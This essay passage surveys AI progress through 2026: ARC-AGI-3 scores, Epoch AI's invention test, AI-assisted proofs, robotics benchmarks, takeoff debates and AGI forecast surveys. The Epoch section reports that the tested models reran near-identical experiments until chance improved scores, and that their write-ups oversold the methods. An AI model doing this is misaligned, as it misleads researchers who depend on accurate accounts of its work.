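ARC-AGI-3 is now a much better test of the prediction about unfamiliar games. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the tests, launched it in March with the announcement "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

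Little changed for a few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% "scandalous" because the model was so good at other things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported results for GPT-6 Astra, and in December Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported results for the newest models.

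| Model | Keeping only its own notes | Also keeping its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI at launch, March 2026 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The early and late scores are not strictly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, scoring originally compared a model's efficiency with the second-best human player's, and now compares it with more typical human play.

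The human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that every person does. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. When it kept its earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than these successful players on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

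Memory makes a large difference to how well AI systems perform. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Testing models with these settings on seems a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago, although ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

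Memory also makes it harder to measure fluid ability by how much extra thinking helps. With only its notes, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting turned off and 62.7% at the highest setting. When it kept its earlier reasoning and moves, it scored 96.7% with the setting off, which left little room for improvement. By this measure, the same model appears to have considerable fluid ability in the first case and very little in the second. This is probably because a player who remembers each move and its result can learn a game by playing it, without thinking for long before any one move.

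Astra's notes look very much like the work of fluid intelligence. Astra made up a shorthand for the machinery in each game and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. It could not have learned the rules of an unseen game from its training text. But it may have had a good deal of practice at similar games, since ARC Prize has published some of them. Many of the human players will have played video games too.

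The prediction that models would fail at unfamiliar games has not held up, at least for games of this kind. The prediction about practice material has held up better, because digital games are easy to produce and score. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas.

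### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by Epoch AI, a research group, to test whether AI models can invent. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new way to improve a trained model and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. It compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

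On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the method slowing down training, and Sol seems to have reached this result by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the methods sound new and effective.

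This fits the view that models lean on what they already know, but the follow-up tests do not. GPT-6 Astra had evidently memorised details of the human paper, and in another trial Fable 5 received its full text, yet neither matched the paper's result. Both had the idea but could not carry it out well enough, so a lack of new ideas cannot have been the only problem.

The models had to match an invention good enough to publish. No human took the same test, so Epoch did not measure how often a competent researcher with the same equipment and no knowledge of the paper would succeed. One invention is also a very small sample. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives similar evidence from two case studies in which agents fell short, and warns that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

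### New proofs

A language model has now contributed a new and correct idea to mathematics. As late as 2025, sceptics could ask why none had done so in any science after reading so much of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did so badly in Epoch's study, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture was that every network has a set of loops that together use each of its edges exactly twice, provided that no single edge is the only link between two parts of the network. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces together use each of the twelve edges exactly twice.

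The most famous proof of autumn 2026 is of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), and adding up these fractions gives an estimate of how many primes there are below *x*. For a million the estimate is about 130 too high, since the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that once *x* is above a few thousand the error is always less than

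√*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π

For a million, this limit is about 550. Computers had checked the hypothesis over enormous ranges, and most mathematicians believed it, but nobody could rule out an exception beyond them. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved that there are no exceptions. Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force.

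Claude's training data must have included the Riemann hypothesis many thousands of times, along with a century and a half of failed attempts to prove it, but could not have included a proof because none existed. This is a very clear case of a result that was not in the stored knowledge. A mathematician worked with Claude, so it is less clear how much of the result to credit to the model. Sol's proof is better evidence of what a model can do.

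Even if these proofs recombine known techniques, so do most human proofs. Mathematicians learn techniques from books and teachers, and they call a proof original if nobody has combined them in that way before. ARC Prize's explanation, as Faisal reports it, is that AI can now work exhaustively through a problem once someone has stated it formally. A formal statement gives the model something to check its attempts against. The model also had this in the games, but would not have it when deciding which training method is worth inventing.

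Sol could settle a conjecture from the 1970s but scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve. That combination would be astonishing in a person. It is hard to see how a single level of fluid intelligence could describe Sol.

### How much experience does each learner need?

Machines often need far more practice than people. By one estimate, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against versions of itself to reach the top league. A human professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have played about 23 years of games.

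The ratio is even larger for language. Someone who hears or reads 15,000 words a day takes in about 110 million words in 20 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many as the person takes in.

Children take in more than words, however. If each of the million or so nerve fibres from each eye carries one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes, roughly twice as much data as 15 trillion tokens of text contain. But children who are born blind also learn to talk, so most of that data cannot be necessary for language. People do seem to learn language from much less data than current AI systems, and vision does not explain the difference.

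Evolution may explain part of the difference, though its contribution is hard to measure. If we count all the animals that lived and died while brains were evolving, human learning rests on far more trial and error than any model's training. But the genome that evolution passes on to each person has about three billion letters and would fit in 750 megabytes, much less than a large model's parameters need. That is too small to hold everything an adult knows, but it can hold the plan for a brain that learns quickly.

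For many purposes, the most useful comparison is between an educated person and a trained model when both face something new. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model needs less experience than the typical successful player, but it is not cheaper. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. Electricity equal to the energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

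Machines can also solve unfamiliar puzzles without being trained on text from the internet. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. With no other training data, it solved 44% of the test puzzles in Chollet's original set, though only 7% in the harder second version. Faisal reports that another small network, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the second version. Neither network can do anything except solve puzzles.

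### Learning after training

A person in a new job learns as she works, and after a year she does from habit what she once had to look up. A released language model can learn during a task by keeping records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test ideas about a game's rules with short sequences of moves. They record the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and code they can reuse. The best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, although nobody had trained the model's parameters on the test games.

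This is real learning, but it works like a notebook. The model has to reread its notes each time, and if someone deletes them, it loses what it learned. After a year in an office, it would have a year's worth of notes and the same underlying skills as on its first day. Its developers can turn experience into skill by training it on records of its work, as AlphaGo's engineers did with the results of the search. They do this in batches, when they choose, and for a released model it usually means releasing a new version.

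Once developers have retrained a model to add a skill, every copy of the retrained model has it, but people each have to learn a skill separately. The Polar Inuit had to do this when visitors taught them to make kayaks again.

That separation between learning and use is a difference in kind between current models and people, though engineers may remove it. The ability to copy a skill is another. The amount of text that models need is a difference of degree, but a very large one that nobody has fully explained. The original contrast between machines that know and people who think is less well supported. People and models both turn reasoning into stored skill, and both do worse in an unfamiliar format. The best models can now work out the rules of a strange game and prove theorems that nobody had proved before. They are still unreliable at choosing and completing open-ended research, but most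 people have never invented a training method either, and we cannot tell from Epoch's study how far the models are behind a typical researcher.

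## Does human specialisation make it easier or harder for machines to match people at every task?

Writers who agree that human intelligence is specialised draw opposite conclusions about machines. In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that intelligence belongs to a particular body, upbringing and environment, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. MIRI's reply quotes his view that even an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a clever person. Kilov also considers human ability narrow, but infers that engineers could reach AGI by accumulating narrow skills, without discovering any deep principle of intelligence.

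Specialisation alone supports neither conclusion. Each needs a further premise, and in both cases that premise is about machines.

### Why the target might be easier to reach

If people can do only a limited range of things, a machine needs only those abilities to match them, rather than the universal method it would need if people could learn to do anything. Kilov describes such a machine as an "archipelago of experts" made of specialised modules. One module might diagnose eye disease while another plans deliveries. He compares skills with tools. A pocketknife can open a bottle of wine, but a corkscrew does it better, so many pocketknives include one.

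This inference holds only if engineers can list the parts of human ability and build each one at a reasonable cost, and even a finite list can be very long. The machine would also need a way to choose which module to use. A customer who rings about a bill may also have a broken boiler and a husband in hospital, and whatever chooses the module to answer her has to understand a little about all three. People also take up jobs that did not exist when they left school, so a machine with a fixed set of modules would fall behind unless it could make new ones.

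The knowledge premise also seems to imply that machines can match people more easily. If people owe most of their achievements to what earlier generations worked out, a machine doesn't have to work it out again, and much of it is in books and on the internet. This argument assumes that the written part is enough, which may not be true even for people. Kilov cites a 1986 study in which graduates who had studied economics answered everyday economic questions no better than graduates who had not.

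Another argument is that brains are physical objects, so some arrangement of matter can do whatever people do. Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's reply that the standard response to a supposed proof that AGI is impossible is to ask, "Why doesn't your argument rule out humans?" This existence proof works even if human intelligence is not general. It is slightly more useful if people are specialised, because it then shows that matching them does not require universal intelligence.

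To predict that machines will match people at every task, we also have to assume that engineers can reproduce or replace what brains do, with the materials, methods and money they will have. Birds had shown for thousands of years that something heavier than air could fly, but nobody could have used them to predict when the first aeroplane would fly. The brain shows that one basic design can become a chess champion or a surgeon, depending on its training, but not that a single machine could do everything, since no single brain does.

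Yudkowsky argues that engineers don't have to follow evolution's route, in reply to people who suspect that evolution gave us abilities engineers will never copy. Natural selection never produced steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads to them, yet people build skyscrapers and cars.

### Why it might be harder

If the human mind is a collection of specialised abilities that evolved over millions of years, engineers may have to build each ability separately, with separate data. This assumes that machine abilities divide in the same places as human ones, which they need not do. The same transformer architecture, for instance, can handle vision, speech and text. Some human abilities evolved to be separate because of constraints, such as the limited space inside a skull, that may not apply to a computer.

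A better reason for pessimism is that people know many things that nobody has written down. Recipes usually say to knead dough until it is smooth and elastic. An experienced baker can feel when it is ready, but could not describe it much more precisely than that. Robots often lack even simpler know-how. The Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (华尔街见闻, October 2026) described a test in which language models controlled simulated robots. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

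The missing knowledge in that case fitted into one short sentence. Probably few people had ever written it down, because anyone who has carried a pot already knows it. The obstacle would be permanent only if machines had no other way to acquire such knowledge, but they can at least practise and learn from recordings of people.

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, has tested the second of these. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered. They finished the whole job in 56% of trials when their network was first trained on a large dataset of human behaviour, compared with 9% when that stage was left out and the rest of the training was the same. So records of what people do can supply some of what text leaves out. The robots still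 needed training on these three chores elsewhere, which supports the view that each skill needs its own data. They also failed to finish in almost half of the trials, which is too often for them to be much help in a home.

The last reason is that new knowledge often requires experiments, and thinking faster does not make them run faster. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. Yudkowsky himself accepts a version of this. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but whose computers do not, and guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. If they spend a share *w* of their time waiting for results, the overall gain is

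1 ÷ [*w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000]

A 50-fold gain in progress means that researchers spend only about 2% of their time waiting. If they spend half their time waiting, thinking 1,000 times faster won't quite double their progress.

The need to wait for experiments may limit how far machines can go beyond people, but it is a weak reason to doubt that machines can match them, because human researchers have to wait for the same experiments. Most jobs don't depend on new discoveries anyway, since plumbers and bookkeepers use the existing knowledge of their trades. Waiting could still delay the development of such machines, because AI research also depends on experiments. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that the delay must be long. He argues that a system can need some experience without needing "three decades instead of three days".

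### Most tasks and the last task

The disagreement over whether tasks draw on separate skills or shared ones matters most for predictions that machines will do *everything* people can do. A model with invented numbers illustrates why.

Suppose people can do 1,000 tasks, and machines master each one independently of the rest. The waiting times are exponential with an average of 10 years, which means that any task still unmastered has the same chance, about 9.5%, of falling in the next year, however long it has held out. After *t* years, the expected share of tasks that machines have mastered is

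1 − e^(−*t*/10)

The share reaches half after 10 × ln 2, or about 7 years, and 90% after 10 × ln 10, or about 23 years. The last task takes much longer. When *n* tasks remain, the average wait for the next one to fall is 10/*n* years. The expected date of the last is therefore the sum of all these waits:

10 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 75 years

The final ten tasks account for 29 of those years, and the very last one for 10.

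At the other extreme, all 1,000 tasks might depend on one shared ability, so that machines match people at every task once they acquire it. We can also suppose that the tasks form ten independent groups of 100, and that machines match people at all the tasks in a group at the same time.

| How the tasks are linked | Half mastered | 90% mastered | All mastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent tasks | year 7 | year 23 | year 75 |
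| Ten independent groups | year 6 | year 19 | year 29 |
| One shared ability | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |

(These are average dates. In every row, each individual task has an average wait of 10 years.)

Two forecasters could therefore agree on how soon machines will master a typical task but disagree by 65 years about when machines will master every task, because they differ on how general machine progress is.

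The model represents human generality only as the number of tasks people can do. If people could do 10,000 independent tasks instead of 1,000, machines would match them at the last one around year 98 instead of year 75, but the dates for matching them at half and 90% of tasks would not change. If all machine skills depended on one shared ability, the final date would not change either. The forecast therefore depends much less on the breadth of human intelligence, which LeCun and Hassabis argued about, than on how closely machine skills are linked.

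One task with a very long wait can delay matching people at every task more than thousands of ordinary tasks do. If 999 of the independent tasks keep their average wait of 10 years but the other has an average wait of 200, the expected date for matching people at all of them moves to about year 213, while the dates for half and 90% of them hardly change.

Even if one shared ability underlies every task, harder tasks might need more of it, so machines would match people at one task after another instead of all at once. The time between matching people at most tasks and at all of them would depend on how quickly the ability grew. So a model that is good at one task and bad at another could be improving through one shared ability or through separate ones. It is more informative to check whether its performance on different tasks rises at the same time.

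### Work that machines can do in writing

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines a very large sample of work for two patterns of AI progress. Progress comes in crashing waves if models go quickly from failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and as a rising tide if they improve gradually at many kinds of task together.

The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. They used GPT-4 to find tasks on which a language model could save at least a tenth of a worker's time, which gave them 12,078 written examples of 6,648 tasks. Five of 41 language models answered each example, and people with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without changes.

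Across all the models, 60% of answers reached that standard. Just under half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Models did only slightly worse on tasks that take people longer. Each tenfold increase in length lowered the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.27, so a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier found a drop of 1.08 on research and programming tasks, which would reduce the same 60% to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of work explains the difference, because many of METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have one definite answer.

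Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and by similar amounts in nearly all families of jobs. The best models succeeded on about 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, models will succeed on 88–97% of the tasks in the study by 2030, depending on task length. The researchers regard this as the fast end of what to expect, since growth in computing power may slow. But their data stop before the jumps in ability of 2026, so progress could also be faster than projected.

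This is good evidence that one improvement in a language model can help with many kinds of work, as in the bottom row of the table. But it covers a favourable part of the list, because the first filter removed tasks on which a language model would be of little use, and machines are most likely to match people at those tasks last. Installation and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, 69%, because the survey left out the purely physical part of the job. A model might do well at explaining a boiler fault to a customer without being able to fix the boiler.

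The prompts also contained all the information each task required. At work, finding that information is often much of the job. A new manager may need months to learn which supplier always delivers late and which figures in the monthly report nobody believes, because her colleagues know these things but have never written them down. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such information may be difficult or expensive to supply in practice.

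An average success rate of 95% can also describe two different situations. Models might fail one attempt in 20 on every task, or they might always succeed on 19 tasks and always fail on the twentieth. In the first case, models could usually do any single task, but a job with 20 independent steps would go entirely right only 36% of the time. In the second, a person would still have to do the twentieth task.

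OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish work for its own researchers without human help. The estimated success rates rose overall but differed widely between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Work handed to agents | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
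| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The two groups improved by almost the same number of percentage points, much as Mertens and colleagues found for other work. But researchers may also have become better at choosing what to hand over, and OpenAI warns that the figures do not distinguish this from any change in the agents' ability.

A separate estimate, for August to mid-October, compared kinds of technical work within one company. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code to run finished models and serve them to users. Depending on which figure they saw, readers would think the agents were close to replacing engineers or years away from it.

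Choosing what to work on may be even harder for machines. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers at OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in ideas. If these accounts are right, the agents' research judgment is improving along with their other abilities, but from a lower starting point.

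### Physical work

Forecasts about robots have long been too optimistic. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a minister who promised in 2005 that every South Korean household would have one by 2020. Until recently, physical work looked like a clear example of a separate group of tasks, in which machines' progress in language was of little help.

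*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, in the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good. Astra is a general-purpose model, and Williams links the result to a large improvement in its spatial reasoning, which had already appeared in its designs for houses and car parts.

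One painting is weak evidence, but broader tests support the same conclusion. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot-control systems on five sets of tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. On tasks that need precision, the leading system made no measurable progress for a year, and then its odds of success rose 21-fold in three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

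So a large group of physical tasks has begun to improve for much the same reason as written ones. In the waiting-time model, two groups that seemed independent are linked. But Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) found that the link is loose. In the study, language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only its own notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

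GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts between them, the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished with a single piece of laundry in the washing machine. As Moravec would have expected, the tasks that every model failed are ones that most people do with little attention.

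A model may also fail to use knowledge when controlling a body that it can use in conversation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put Claude models into six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but in the simulations they often misunderstood what was around them. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so such accidents would be much rarer in ordinary use. But a model that would never agree in writing to give a toddler a knife may still do it if it fails to recognise the knife or the toddler.

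Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that robots, unlike language models, have no internet-sized collection of data to learn from. Robots may therefore be unable to use washing machines until somebody collects the data, as Figure is doing for beds and towels, or until general ability has grown enough to make the data unnecessary. The results from 2026 are consistent with either possibility.

### From chimpanzees to people

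An old argument about chimpanzees also concerns whether machine abilities will arrive together or one at a time. Although chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, they use simple tools such as sticks, while people have travelled to the Moon. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether AI might make a similar leap in ability.

Yudkowsky attributes the difference mainly to brains. In MIRI's reply, he notes that people share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, so a fairly small change in design must have had enormous effects. He uses this to argue against inferring a limit on AI from the cleverest people who have lived. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee could have concluded from the cleverest chimpanzees that nobody would ever build a rocket. He thinks the differences among people are tiny compared with those among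 possible minds, because all people share the same basic brain design.

On this reading, AI could improve suddenly. Engineers might find a change that looks minor but helps with nearly everything. The change from ape to human looked minor too, and someone watching chimpanzees a few million years ago would not have predicted spacecraft. After such a change in AI, machines would match people at the tasks in quick succession, with little warning.

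Hanson gave more credit to content, the large stock of facts, methods and tools that a capable mind uses, and expected AI to improve through many small advances by many different groups. Vinding makes a related argument from history. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn science as people do now, but for thousands of generations there was no science to learn, so the large leap came later, through culture. He adds that human brains are not superior in every way, since chimpanzees have better working memory than people and beat them at some maze games.

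Vinding also argues that a species can make this leap only once, because going from no physics to some physics is a change of kind, unlike improving physics that is already good. He quotes Hanson's reply to the idea that we will understand future machines no better than goldfish understand us. Hanson says goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas "human cognition is general enough" to understand a wide variety of possible minds, including more capable ones. Someone who holds that people are narrowly specialised would find this argument harder to use.

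If Hanson and Vinding are right, a machine would need more than a better learning method to become good at everything. It would also have to acquire the content for each field, which would spread progress over time and across many organisations. Vinding concludes that a sudden takeoff, in which a single AI project quickly gets far ahead of all others, is unlikely.

He supports the gradual view with the history of chess. Players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one will beat another. A beginner has about 300, Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. By this measure a beginner is more than three times as far from Carlsen as Carlsen is from perfection, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all people are about equally clever. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating Kasparov.

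Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed every human Go player after only three days of training. That figure leaves out the decades researchers took to find the training method, whereas Vinding counts years of research. Machines can be slow to reach the human range and still pass through it very quickly once researchers find the right method. The sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is a recent example.

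The cultural explanation also gives less reason to expect slow progress than it may seem to. People needed thousands of years to accumulate their knowledge because they had to discover it, and each child still has to learn it from the beginning. A language model can train on a large part of it in months. Even if culture explains nearly all of the gap between us and chimpanzees, a machine that learns well could cover much of that gap quickly, then slow down when it reached what nobody had recorded or discovered. Machines would then match people at most tasks long before they matched them at every task.

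The two explanations are compatible. Herrmann and colleagues found that small children are no better than chimpanzees at physical puzzles but far better at learning from others. A limited change in the brain may have made culture possible, and culture then developed other human abilities over a very long time. AI seems to have repeated parts of this in an odd order, starting with the accumulated text. Although the models still cannot load a washing machine, they then became good at robot control within about three months, without much of the bodily experience that every toddler has.

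## What do forecasts of human-level AI predict, and how much depends on the word "all"?

Machines may match people at most tasks long before they match them at every task, so a forecast should depend heavily on whether it is about most tasks or all of them. Survey dates do vary greatly with the wording, but some wordings produce later dates even though the target looks the same or easier.

### What the questions ask

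Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used a fairly modest standard for human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 549 philosophers and AI researchers when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. The average was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and some people chose very late ones.

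One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most". A list of professions counts lighthouse keepers and shop assistants once each, so a machine could do most of the professions on the list without being able to do the jobs most people have.

They called their target "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, uses the same name for something much harder. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023 and received answers from 2,778 AI researchers, 15% of those with working email addresses, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others to date the full automation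 of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The shared name has confused even specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, at one point describes the AI Impacts result in Müller and Bostrom's wording.

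The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

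The forecasting site Metaculus avoids both "most" and "every" by listing tests that a single system must pass. They include a robotics test and, according to a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, a two-hour conversation in which the system exchanges text, images and sound with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. At least some people can pass each test, but none of the tests requires showing that the system could do a job. In early December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030.

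| | Scope | Human standard | Cost limit | Does physical work count? | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | None | Yes, but "most" could leave much of it out | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (HLMI) | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (FAOL) | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Yes | 2116 |
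| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times the human cost | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | A fixed set of tests | Differs by test | None | One robotics test | 2030 |

### Every task, or every occupation?

The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, compared with 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues find this gap surprising because occupations consist of tasks. A dentist, for example, examines teeth, drills them, calms nervous patients and keeps records. If machines could do these and all other tasks better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

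Different researchers answered the two questions, so the gap could arise without any of them contradicting themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, though they mention some differences between the questions. Only respondents asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Anyone who feared a war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL, but this would add several decades only if they thought such a disaster very likely.

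The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, researchers had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too. A researcher who had just thought of midwives, for example, would probably give a late date for the automation of everything. Researchers asked about tasks had no such reminder and may have had ordinary tasks in mind. In the earlier waiting-time model, the last few tasks had a large effect on the date for all of them. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some people to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

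Some researchers may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that FAOL requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. It is an easy mistake to make because "full automation of labour" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, which could come long after the machines that make it possible.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined the individual answers. Half the researchers in each group gave the number of years until the chance reached a stated level, and the other half gave the chance within a stated number of years. These are the median answers.

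| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Forecasts differ greatly depending on how the question is asked, even when the target stays the same. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI typically said 20, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years typically reached 50% only at 40 years.

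The answers about occupations were also polarised. One large group thought full automation by 2100 almost certain, and another thought it almost impossible. The published date of 2116 comes from averaging these probabilities, so it doesn't describe a view that most researchers held. Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers about tasks and occupations and use medians, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This method uses all the answers, but if the two sets are inconsistent, a date between them isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Adamczewski also found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, which makes the researchers look more confident of early success than they were.

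### How the task forecasts have fared

The 2023 survey also asked for forecasts about 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Three of these forecasts are worth comparing with what AI had done by late 2026.

Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model, or train an existing model further, without human help. This happened early, since the models in Epoch AI's test of invention ran such training themselves.

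Researchers also thought AI would probably be able to fold laundry within ten years, by 2033. That forecast looks reasonable so far. Figure's household robots can already fold towels, though they often fail to finish their chores, and towels are easier to fold than shirts.

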